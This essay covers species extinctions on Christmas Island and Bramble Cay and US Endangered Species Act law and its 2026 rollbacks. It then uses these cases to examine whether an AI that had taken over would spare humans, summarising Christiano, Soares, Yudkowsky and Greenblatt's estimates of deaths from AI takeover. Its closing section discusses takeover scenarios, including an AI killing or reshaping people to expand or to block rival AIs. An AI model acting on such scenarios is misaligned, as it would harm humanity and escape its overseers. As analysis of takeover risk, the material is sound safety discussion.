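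Papers published by the Australian Government show that officials knew of the danger by September 2006, when the committee that advises the minister on threatened species recorded that the bat would soon be extinct if its decline continued and that captive breeding might become necessary. In early 2007 researchers put the population at 500 to 1,000. In January 2009 an expedition found four bats in a single roost. Mongabay's *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012) reports that Lindy Lumsden, the biologist who had studied the bats longest, thought there might be 20 left at most and warned that the species would probably be extinct within six months.

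Lumsden proposed catching the remaining bats and breeding them for ten years, at a cost of 4.9 million Australian dollars. That comes to 490,000 dollars a year, less than half a millionth of Australia's economic output at the time.

The committee met by telephone on 3 February. Its chair, Bob Beeton, had asked in a paper whether "highly targeted single species recovery" was a good use of large sums when the whole island's wildlife was in decline. Members also wondered whether the bat was distinct from its relatives, and whether the money would do more good if spent on the island's wildlife in general. John Woinarski, a member who later led the investigation, took part in the call.

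Peter Garrett, the environment minister, declined to start a breeding programme for the Christmas Island pipistrelle. According to Scientific American's *Can the last 20 Christmas Island pipistrelle bats be saved?*, he said the risks were unacceptably high, the bats were hard to catch and nobody knew how to keep them alive. He set up a trial with a related species instead, but Michael Pennay, a bat specialist, told The Independent that the pipistrelle would be extinct before the trial produced results.

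Leaving the bats alone was almost certain to end in extinction, so even a one-in-ten chance of success would have justified trying to catch them, though Garrett was right that catching them might kill them. The trial could help only if it finished before the bats died out.

On 1 July Garrett agreed to the capture. When biologists reached the island in August, they could detect only one bat, which they failed to catch. They last heard it on 26 August, according to the Invasive Species Council's *Extinct Christmas Island pipistrelle*.

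The delay was long for a population declining this fast. Numbers fell from between 500 and 1,000 bats to 20 in two years, halving about every five months. At that rate, the four bats seen in January would have become one or two by August. Woinarski and colleagues are not sure that capturing bats in January would have saved the species, but an attempt then would have had a much better chance.

### The Bramble Cay melomys

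The Bramble Cay melomys, a small brown rodent, lived on a five-hectare island of sand between Australia and New Guinea that rises only three metres above the sea. There were several hundred in 1978 and about 90 in 1998. Later surveys using the same trapping methods caught 10 in 2002 and 12 in 2004.

In *Recovery Plan for the Bramble Cay Melomys Melomys rubicola*, Latch (2008) names erosion as the main threat and warns that a major cyclone could wipe out the species. The plan includes monitoring, searches for other populations, weed control and publicity, but not captive breeding or moving some of the animals to a safer island. Latch considers climate change unlikely to have any major impact on their survival while the plan is in force.

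According to Woinarski and colleagues, Queensland's environment department, or one or two key people in it, opposed captive breeding in general and refused to accept a plan that included it. The federal department, which had final responsibility, gave way. Nobody then carried out even the agreed plan. The investigators found no record of any work to conserve the melomys, and think governments probably spent nothing on it beyond the cost of writing the plan.

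The last reported sighting of the Bramble Cay melomys was in 2009. A thorough search in 2014 found none, and the most likely cause of its extinction is that storm surges flooded the island. Rising seas make such floods worse, so it may be the first species that climate change has wiped out by raising the sea level.

Woinarski and colleagues also criticise the federal government for rejecting a research grant for the melomys in 2013. By then nobody had reported one for about four years, so the money would probably have come too late. An earlier rescue would have been fairly simple. Woinarski says in Australian Geographic's *Another mammal is gone. When will we learn?* that setting up a captive population is "pretty easy to do", and it would presumably have cost less than breeding a bat that nobody had ever kept in captivity. Conservationists eventually got approval for captive breeding, but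 it took five months, and there were no animals left to catch.

The third extinct species was the Christmas Island forest skink, a brown lizard. In 2006 an expert in the federal environment department tried to nominate it for the threatened species list, but a superior told him not to. The government listed it in January 2014, and the last known forest skink died in captivity that May.

### Rescues from a handful of animals

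New Zealand's black robin was in a worse position than the pipistrelle. In 1980 only five were left, all in the Chatham Islands, and only one female, Old Blue, was producing young. Don Merton of the New Zealand Wildlife Service and his team moved her eggs to the nests of another small bird, the Chatham Island tit, so that she would lay again. There are now more than 250 black robins, all descended from Old Blue and her mate. The team was lucky that she was still breeding at about nine, an age few black robins reach. But the recovery of this small, plain bird from a remote place shows that such a species can recover despite the usual bias in funding.

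By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. Biologists planned to capture them for breeding, but opponents had a strong argument because a chick had died in 1980 while biologists were handling it. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued in 1986 to keep the last wild condors free, and lost. By 1987 biologists had caught all the remaining wild condors, which brought the captive population to 27. Zoos bred them, and there are now more than 500 condors, most of them in the wild. The programme had cost more than 35 million dollars by 2007 and was then costing about 2 million a year. It cannot stop soon, because condors still die from eating lead ammunition in carcasses.

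Captive breeding has kept two of Christmas Island's lizards, the blue-tailed skink and Lister's gecko, from extinction. *Somewhat saved* describes the programme, which the Australian government began in 2009 after concluding that it probably could not control the threats to the lizards before they died out. Both species disappeared from the wild soon afterwards, but since 2019 conservationists have released the skinks on small islands elsewhere in the Indian Ocean. Woinarski and colleagues say the loss of the bat and the forest skink prompted the government to act.

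### Caring about a species and acting in time

Australian authorities were willing to support rescues of both the bat and the melomys, but only when it was too late. Garrett declined the bat's rescue in February, when the chance of success was higher, and approved it in July. Publicity may have increased the pressure on him between those months. Officials also approved a captive colony of melomys after the animals had disappeared. These late approvals do not fit the simplest explanation for the losses, that Australians did not value the species enough to pay, although the committee's doubts about spending millions on one bat do fit it.

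The rule for comparing options leaves out the steps that come before a choice. Somebody has to notice the danger and put the choice to a person who can make it while there are still animals to save. The weight, w, only affects what that person then chooses. People with a small preference for a species' survival may therefore be willing to pay for a rescue even if none of them would start one.

Woinarski and colleagues found that the environment minister was responsible for threatened species in general, but nobody below him was clearly answerable for any particular one. Recovery plans were vague about who should do what. No agency faced consequences for letting a species die out, and the government held no formal inquiry into any of the three extinctions.

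Lumsden fought hard for the pipistrelle, but this was not enough without control of the permits or the money. Merton, by contrast, worked for the agency in charge of New Zealand's wildlife and could put his plans into practice. Quick access to small sums would help people in Lumsden's position. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues that the world has more than enough resources to conserve every threatened species, and that small, rapid grants might do it for less than the usual estimates.

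*Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* finds that conservation work is absent or clearly insufficient for 58 per cent of the world's threatened land species, although some work may be missing from the databases. Few of these species' declines are measured as closely as the pipistrelle's was.

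## How law protects animals, and how protection is withdrawn

No Australian official faced legal consequences for letting the Christmas Island pipistrelle die out. In the United States, members of the public can sue the government for putting a protected species at risk. In 1978 a law student and his allies used this right to stop a nearly finished dam that threatened a three-inch fish. Congress then changed the law and had the dam finished.

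Laws that protect animals are rules that humans write and enforce against other humans. The animals can neither vote nor sue. In 1988 a US federal appeals court remarked that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". But in 2004 the same court dismissed a suit that a lawyer had filed in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to restrict the Navy's use of sonar. It ruled that the Endangered Species Act lets people sue but not animals.

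### How the Endangered Species Act works

Congress passed the Act in 1973, with only four votes against the final version in the House of Representatives. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers it for most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service does so for most marine species.

Protection begins when one of these agencies lists a species as endangered or threatened, which anyone can petition it to do. An endangered species is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and a threatened species is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The agency must base its decision on the scientific evidence, without considering what protection would cost. Congress made an exception for insect pests that pose an overwhelming risk to people, so the government could refuse to list a dangerous mosquito.

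Once a species is listed as endangered, nobody may "take" its members. The Act defines "take" to include harassing, harming, hunting, shooting, wounding, killing, trapping or capturing an animal. Since 1982 landowners and companies have been able to get permits for take that is incidental to a lawful activity if they submit a plan to limit the damage.

Federal agencies must also consult one of the two wildlife agencies before they build, fund or license anything that may affect a listed species. They must make sure the project is unlikely to jeopardise the species' survival or ruin its critical habitat, the areas the government has designated as essential to it.

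### The dam and the snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and power stations, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 the biologist David Etnier discovered a new species of fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. Nobody knew of any living elsewhere. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and Hiram Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, sued the TVA with his professor Zygmunt Plater and others.

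TVA argued that the dam was almost complete and that Congress had kept funding it after the darter was listed. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency six to three in *TVA v. Hill*, although Congress had spent more than 100 million dollars on the project. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". On this reading, the Act ruled out any federal project that would wipe out a species, however valuable the project was. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented, thought it absurd to apply the Act to a dam that was nearly finished.

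Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which can exempt a project from the Act. Its members are six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected states. Normally, at least five of the seven must agree that there is no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would spare the species.

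The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that the dam's total benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. That September Congress ordered the dam finished anyway, through a clause that the House had added to a spending bill in less than a minute, and the reservoir filled in November.

The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more populations. The government took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 a team of biologists including Thomas Near of Yale concluded that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter and had never been a separate species, though Plater disputes this.

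### An exemption for oil and gas

The committee has rarely met since. In 1979 it allowed a dam in Wyoming on condition that the builders protect whooping cranes. In 1992 it exempted 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in the northern spotted owl's forests, but the government dropped the request after a court ordered an inquiry into whether the White House had improperly lobbied its members.

The committee granted the next exemption on 31 March 2026, at a meeting that lasted 15 minutes, according to WorkBoat's *Federal committee exempts Gulf drillers from Endangered Species Act*. The exemption covers all oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* reports that the committee had never before considered one this broad.

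Under the committee's order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), federal agencies no longer have to consult the wildlife agencies about drilling in the Gulf or ensure that it doesn't jeopardise a species. The drilling is also exempt from the ban on take. The exemption lasts for as long as the drilling continues.

The committee did not apply its usual tests, because the Act obliges it to grant any exemption that the defense secretary finds necessary for national security, and Pete Hegseth had made such a finding on 13 March. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, an analysis by the university's environmental law programme, summarises his reasoning. His main reason was that environmental groups were suing over the government's wildlife assessments for the Gulf. If they won, a court might enforce the Act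 by halting drilling, which would cut the supply of oil that the armed forces need. Hegseth acknowledged that no halt was under way, but wanted to remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes".

The animal most at risk is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. About 50 remain, so even a few deaths would matter. In PBS's *Trump’s Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling*, the law professor Patrick Parenteau says that Trump could become "the first person in history to knowingly extirpate a species". That outcome is far from certain, because the order keeps existing measures to protect wildlife, including steps to stop ships hitting whales. But Harvard EELP says it is unclear how anyone would enforce those measures under the Act now that the drilling is exempt from it.

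Environmental groups have challenged the exemption in three lawsuits. In one, the plaintiffs object that Hegseth gave no evidence of an irreconcilable conflict between drilling and the Act (Earthjustice, *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*). The exemption also ended one of the older cases in June, when a judge dismissed as moot a challenge to the government's 2025 assessment of the Gulf (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

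### Does accidental killing count?

For most of the Act's history, people could break the ban on take without meaning to hurt an animal. Under a definition of "harm" dating from 1975, destroying habitat was illegal if it killed or injured protected animals, for example by leaving them nowhere to breed. The Supreme Court upheld a later version of this definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995).

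The two wildlife agencies abolished the definition in July 2026. Their explanation in the Federal Register, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent from the 1995 ruling. Scalia argued that to take a wild animal has always meant to kill or capture it, and that the other verbs in the Act's list describe acts aimed at particular animals. The agencies add that Congress dealt with habitat separately, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land.

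The change took effect on 14 September. That day Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent his staff a directive that went further, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) quotes from it. Under the directive, an act counts as take only if somebody intentionally directs it at a particular animal and it affects that animal directly and immediately. Nesvik writes that a ship that accidentally hits a whale has not taken it "because the vessel's course was not set against ...". A logger who fells a tree full of bats has not taken them either, unless the purpose was to kill or catch them.

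Dan Ashe, who ran the service under President Obama, says in ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) that this relieves people of responsibility even for "consequences that can be easily predicted". The Interior Department replies that killing, trapping and the other actions the Act lists are still illegal.

Nesvik's reading is hard to reconcile with the permits for incidental take. As the Supreme Court noted in 1995, Congress would have had little reason to create these permits if the ban had never covered accidents. The agencies answer that a fishing crew would need a permit because it may catch a protected fish along with the ones it wants. This gives the permits some purpose, but many have gone to developers and timber companies, which were not trying to catch anything.

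If the courts accept the directive, the ban will cover little except deliberate killing. Most extinctions have been a by-product of other activities, so the ban would no longer cover the main threats. Federal agencies would still have to protect habitat, but that duty would not extend to the many private projects that need no federal money or permission. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition*, a law firm's commentary, describes the old definition as the main way the Act affected private activities.

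The directive sets out whom the service's staff should pursue, but it does not bind judges. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The administration cites that decision to support its new rule, but the decision also allows judges to reject Nesvik's reading. Private citizens can still sue a logger whom the service chooses to ignore.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia are suing over the weakened regulations (Fortozo, 2026, *States sue over loosened ESA regulations*). The Center for Biological Diversity and its allies challenged the directive on 1 October, and the government was defending the new rule in court later that month.

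The government has also made it harder for species to gain protection. Threatened species used to automatically receive most of the protection given to endangered ones, but since July 2026 each newly listed one has needed its own plan. ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) reports that the government had by then listed no species in Trump's second term, compared with about 60 under President Biden. To settle a lawsuit by Texas, the government has also agreed to end the listing of the dunes sagebrush lizard, which lives in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico (Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*).

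### Wolves that recovered

Europe's wolves lost some of their protection because they had recovered, unlike Rice's whale, which was close to extinction when it lost protection. The Bern Convention, a 1979 European wildlife treaty, and EU law both gave wolves strict protection in most countries. By 2023 the EU had about 20,000 wolves, which were killing at least 65,000 farm animals a year. They kill less than 0.1% of the EU's sheep, but the losses fall heavily on some farmers.

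In December 2024 the convention's members voted to lower the wolf's category of protection, and the change took effect in March 2025. The European Parliament voted 371 to 162 that May to make the same change in EU law, and it came into force in July. Governments may now allow wolf hunting as long as they keep the population in good condition. A group of carnivore specialists who advise the IUCN called the change premature because wolves had not yet fully recovered in most parts of the EU.

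In March 2025, before EU law changed, Spain's parliament let regions north of the river Duero hunt wolves again, through an amendment to a law on food waste. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to bring the wolf under hunting law, and Finland opened a quota hunt in January 2026. Sweden has lowered the number of wolves it considers sufficient from 300 to 170.

Courts can still stop these hunts. In July 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Spanish region of Castile and León could not allow wolf hunting while the species was in poor condition in Spain as a whole. Those wolves were already in the lower protection category, so the ruling also matters for countries whose wolves have just been moved into it.

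American wolves have gone on and off the endangered list several times. Biologists released wolves in Yellowstone and Idaho in 1995 and 1996, decades after government hunters had cleared them from the region. The target for the northern Rocky Mountains was at least 300 wolves. By 2009 there were about 1,700, and the government delisted most of them. A judge restored their protection in 2010 because the Fish and Wildlife Service had delisted wolves in some states but not in Wyoming, where it thought state law too weak. In 2011 Congress removed an animal from the list for the first time when it reinstated the delisting through a clause in a budget law and barred the courts from reviewing it.

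Once wolves are delisted, the states manage them. When the federal government delisted wolves in most of the rest of the country in January 2021, Wisconsin held a hunt the next month with a quota of 119. Hunters killed 218 in less than three days. A judge restored federal protection in 2022. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would delist those wolves again and bar courts from reviewing the decision.

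Wolves in the northern Rockies have survived the loss of legal protection. Montana and Idaho allow hunters and trappers to kill hundreds a year, yet the western states had about 2,800 wolves at the end of 2022. The states have a reason to keep a minimum number alive, because the federal government could list the wolves again if they became too rare.

### Does listing save species?

Only 32 of the about 1,700 species listed under the Endangered Species Act since 1973 have gone extinct, according to *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for an environmental group that is suing the government. That is less than 2 per cent, but the figure does not show how many would have died out without the Act.

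Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) credits federal protection with helping to save nearly 300 species. The figure comes from a 2019 paper by Noah Greenwald and three colleagues at the Center for Biological Diversity. They assumed a rate at which endangered species would have gone extinct without protection, calculated how many would have been lost by then, and subtracted the number that actually were. The accuracy of their estimate of 291 species saved therefore depends on the assumed rate.

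Famous recoveries can also be misleading evidence of how well the Endangered Species Act works. The government banned DDT, the pesticide that thinned the bald eagle's eggshells, the year before Congress passed the Act, which people often credit with saving the eagle.

In 2007, Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina tested this more directly by matching listed species with similar unlisted ones and comparing how their conservation status changed. Listed species improved relative to the unlisted ones when the government spent substantial sums on them, but did worse when it spent little. The matching may have missed some of the dangers that led the government to list a species, which would make listing look harmful. But the result suggests that a legal ban achieves little without money.

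Few species recover enough to leave the list. By 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service had removed 54 because they had recovered. One explanation is that protection comes late. Erich Eberhard, David Wilcove and Andrew Dobson found in 2022 that most species had dangerously small populations by the time the government listed them.

### Felling trees before the woodpecker arrives

Listing a species can also hurt it by giving landowners a reason to destroy its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a bird of the American South, nests in holes it digs in living pines that are usually at least 60 years old. Under the old definition of harm, landowners could lose the right to fell the pines around a colony, but they could legally fell pines that were still too young for woodpeckers.

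Suppose a stand of pines is worth 100,000 dollars today and will be worth 320,000 in 20 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later sum is worth about 121,000 dollars now, so the owner should wait. But if there is a chance p that woodpeckers will move in and block the harvest, waiting is worth only (1 − p) × 121,000 dollars. The owner does better to fell the trees now if p is above about 17 per cent. (These figures are invented and ignore whatever the land could grow afterwards.)

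In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether landowners behave this way. They used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, and measured how close each plot was to known woodpecker colonies. After allowing for differences in the timber and the owners, they found that the closer a plot was to woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to fell the trees, and the younger the trees were when felled.

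Land near woodpeckers might differ in ways that Lueck and Michael could not measure, but other research supports their finding. Daowei Zhang found in 2004 that landowners who knew or believed there were woodpeckers within a mile were 25 per cent more likely to cut their forests. Around Tucson, Arizona, John List and two colleagues found that owners developed land sooner if the government had proposed it as critical habitat for a rare pygmy owl.

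As a partial remedy, the government began in 1995 to offer North Carolina's landowners "safe harbor" agreements, which let anyone who improved woodpecker habitat later undo the improvement without penalty. Woodpecker numbers have since grown on both public and private land, and in 2024 the government moved the bird from endangered to threatened. Early felling evidently did not prevent a recovery, though it may have slowed it.

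Nesvik's directive would also remove the reason to fell early, since an owner could wait for the timber to mature and then cut it whether or not woodpeckers lived in it. But the birds would still lose their trees later. Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which sued over the automatic protection of threatened species, argues more narrowly that landowners have no reason to help a species recover unless they see restrictions ease as it does. That would justify lighter rules for the woodpecker now that it is only threatened, but not for species that are still endangered.

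### What keeps these laws in force

An animal can gain legal protection without being rare if enough people care about it. In the 1950s Velma Johnston, a Nevada secretary later known as Wild Horse Annie, began a campaign against the capture of wild horses for pet food. Schoolchildren across the country wrote to Congress. In 1971 both houses unanimously passed a law protecting the horses as "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West". Public feeling has protected them ever since, even when killing those held in captivity would have saved a great deal of money.

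The Endangered Species Act depends on lawsuits because the agencies that enforce it answer to the president, who may oppose it. Citizens can sue only if they have a personal stake in the case. In 1992 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over American-funded projects abroad. Two members of the group that sued had seen the habitat of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants in Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but the Court ruled that this was not enough without definite plans. An endangered animal that nobody visits or studies is therefore harder to defend in court, even if it is close to extinction.

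Judges can still rule against a government that wants a project to proceed. In December 2026, a judge found that the Trump administration had violated the Endangered Species Act over a planned sale of deep-sea mining leases in the Pacific, according to Wisevoter's *Judge Rules Trump Administration Violated Endangered Species Act* (2026). But Congress can override judges or bar them from reviewing a decision, as it did for the Tellico Dam and the wolves of the Rockies.

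The Act's last defence is its support among voters. In 2018 Jeremy Bruskotter and colleagues reported that about four in five Americans supported the Act and only one in ten opposed it, which helps to explain why no Congress has repealed it. But the administration did not need a vote in Congress to change the meaning of "harm", and few Americans are likely to choose a president on that issue.

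## Would an AI that cares slightly about humans spare them?

In the United States, people sue on behalf of endangered animals, and most voters support the law that protects them. After an AI takeover, humans would have no such protection, because no court or electorate could make the AI do anything. Their survival would depend on how much the AI cared about them, how much it would have to give up to leave them alone, and whether they had anything to offer it.

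Paul Christiano thinks an AI that cared even a tiny amount about humans might spare them. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thinks handing power to AI would probably be a mistake even if those people survived. He set out his argument in online exchanges with Nate Soares, who thinks survival is much less likely. The probabilities in this debate are personal judgements, since nobody has any data on AI takeovers.

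### Why a tiny weight might be enough

Christiano starts from human behavior, estimating that people collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. Total spending on nature supports this, though much of that spending serves human needs.

His next premise is that sparing humans would take few of the AI's resources. An AI that had taken over could expand into space, where it would find nearly all its resources. Wrecking Earth's environment would let it build faster at first, but Christiano guesses that keeping the planet livable would delay it by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

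A month costs so little because the main loss from waiting is that the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach. Suppose that the resources within reach shrink by one part in 5 billion a year. Then

Cost of a month's delay = 1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1 part in 60 billion

An AI willing to spend a millionth of its resources on humans would be setting aside 60,000 times what is needed to spare them. The estimate is a guess about technology that nobody has built, but even if Christiano's highest figure, a billionth, is a hundred times too low, sparing humans would still take less than a millionth of the AI's resources.

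The last premise is that an AI would care this much. Humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent mind, and they do care this much about weaker creatures. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be a messy mixture, like human preferences, and would be surprised if none of them favoured the creatures that built it. Sparing humans would take so few resources that it would hardly put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to behave kindly. He could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that an AI would care a little, but not 10 per cent.

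If all this is right, slight preferences decide the outcome. That includes slight preferences against humans, which would be just as decisive.

### Soares's replies

Soares argues that an AI could kill humans without disliking them, mostly as a side effect of pursuing other goals. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It might also kill people to prevent them from building another superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

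Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads. If the AI left a gap in the solar collectors to light Earth, it would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault would have to want to give someone $77, and he does not give it to everyone who would like it.

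Christiano agrees that an AI needs some reason to spare people, but disagrees about how likely it is to lack one. He also thinks a powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against a rival built by humans, so fear of such a rival would rarely justify killing everybody.

Soares also doubts that humans are kind to animals in the way that Christiano's argument requires. If 5 dollars would satisfy the preferences of every fish, Soares might pay it, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. An AI that cared about humans in this way might have plans for them that they would hate.

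Christiano replies that most people try something else when they find that their help is unwelcome. Fish cannot object, but humans could tell an AI that they don't want to be killed or remade. Soares answers that people might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up as something they would never have chosen to become. He compares this to giving a teenager the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy.

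This reply gives more reason to doubt that humans would have a good future than to doubt that they would survive. Soares partly accepted this, saying the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking an AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He also said Christiano's argument plausibly supported odds of at least 1 in 1,000.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt, that an AI might begin by caring about existing humans but stop once it understood the world better. He compared this to people who stopped making sacrifices to gods because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become crueller. Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to think. But neither can test what a much more intelligent mind would conclude.

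### Partial alignment

Christiano treats kindness as one preference among many, each receiving a small share of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight.

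They first imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They do not expect this to happen, but the example illustrates how one missing value could spoil the result even if all the others were right.

They then suppose that an AI has millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would affect how it acted on that one. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, just as people who love nature might remove its parasites. Most of Kaebnick's group, for example, found the case for making the parasitic screwworm extinct compelling.

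The preference is also open to interpretation. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the reality to be stranger.

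People survive in several of these futures, so the examples do not refute Christiano's narrower claim that an AI might not kill everyone. But they make it doubtful that a partially aligned AI would give people a life they wanted. An AI needs only a crude concern for humans to keep them alive. To let them flourish, it would have to understand well what they value and want to act on it.

### Greenblatt's estimates

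Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on the question in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2025. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

His broad definition of death includes changing people without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as death, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. Copying someone's mind onto a computer also counts as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. Extinction means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

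Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68, or about 70 per cent

He then makes two adjustments. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on humans, which would overcome most obstacles. The AI might also not want to expand quickly. These leave a chance of about 25 per cent that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He adds two other causes of death:

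| Cause | What Greenblatt expects | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

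0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half

This is an average over very different outcomes, and he is not predicting that half of humanity will die.

### Where the motive would come from

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on someone else rewarding the AI for sparing humans. The AI might one day meet aliens who value humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other would do. For example, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might reward AIs that spared their makers, expecting AIs elsewhere to predict this and spare theirs.

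In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later gave separate estimates for two reasons an AI might spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that the AI would itself care enough to do so at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at 75 per cent, provided that it cared about acausal trade and that nobody offered it more for some other outcome.

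If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent, close to Greenblatt's original 85. But he accepts that they are correlated, because a world in which kindness comes easily to intelligent minds would have both kinder AIs and more generous aliens. Without acausal trade, and with the same 20 per cent failure rate, the chance of a sufficient motive falls from about 70 per cent to 28. Anyone who finds such trade far-fetched should therefore be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that to possible dealings with aliens.

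Greenblatt also became a little less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent.

### What "slightly" means

Another reader objected that a small share of an AI's resources could still be a great deal to give up. Suppose that preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy, with around 100 billion stars, out of a billion that the AI could reach. An AI that sets aside a billionth of whatever it owns for humans would make that sacrifice. But an AI might instead put each resource to whatever use it values most. It would then spare Earth only if it valued humans more than about 100 billion times as much as one star used for its own purposes.

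The objector compares this with shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replies that he means the first kind of caring, and that it is common among humans. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He is probably right about people, but their reluctance to kill everyone is more than a slight preference. An AI with the second kind of caring would need to care about humans a lot by its own standards to spare them, even if doing so took only a tiny fraction of its resources. We can't tell from human spending on wildlife which kind of caring an AI would have.

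An AI that cares only slightly about humans might also keep them alive in poor conditions. Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth's environment intact would delay the AI by less than three years and probably by less than one. Moving people into shelters would probably take less than a month, and uploading them might use only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that gave humans very little weight might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, which would count as confinement if done to animals. Greenblatt points out that the AI could later give them a whole star with negligible loss to itself, but most people would still have lost everything they knew except each other.

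### When a small motive would fail

Greenblatt's 20 per cent figure covers several ways in which an AI could care slightly about humans and still let them die, one of which is impatience. A month's delay matters little only to an AI that values resources in the distant future almost as much as resources now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the total value by 0.4 per cent, which is about four million times as large as a billionth. Even at 0.0012 per cent a year, the reduction is a millionth. Greenblatt notes that very impatient AIs would have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans instead.

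An AI competing with other AIs for resources could also have to give up more to spare humans. If it pauses for a month, its rivals may take a large part of those resources, just as another hunter may shoot the bison that one hunter spares. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, if they could trust each other. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

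Finally, the AI might never act on its slight concern for humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but differ from their other work. The Christmas Island pipistrelle died out in much this way, while officials hesitated over a cheap rescue. He thinks an AI might do better, because it could assign some of its enormous capacity to small tasks.

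### Would humans fight back?

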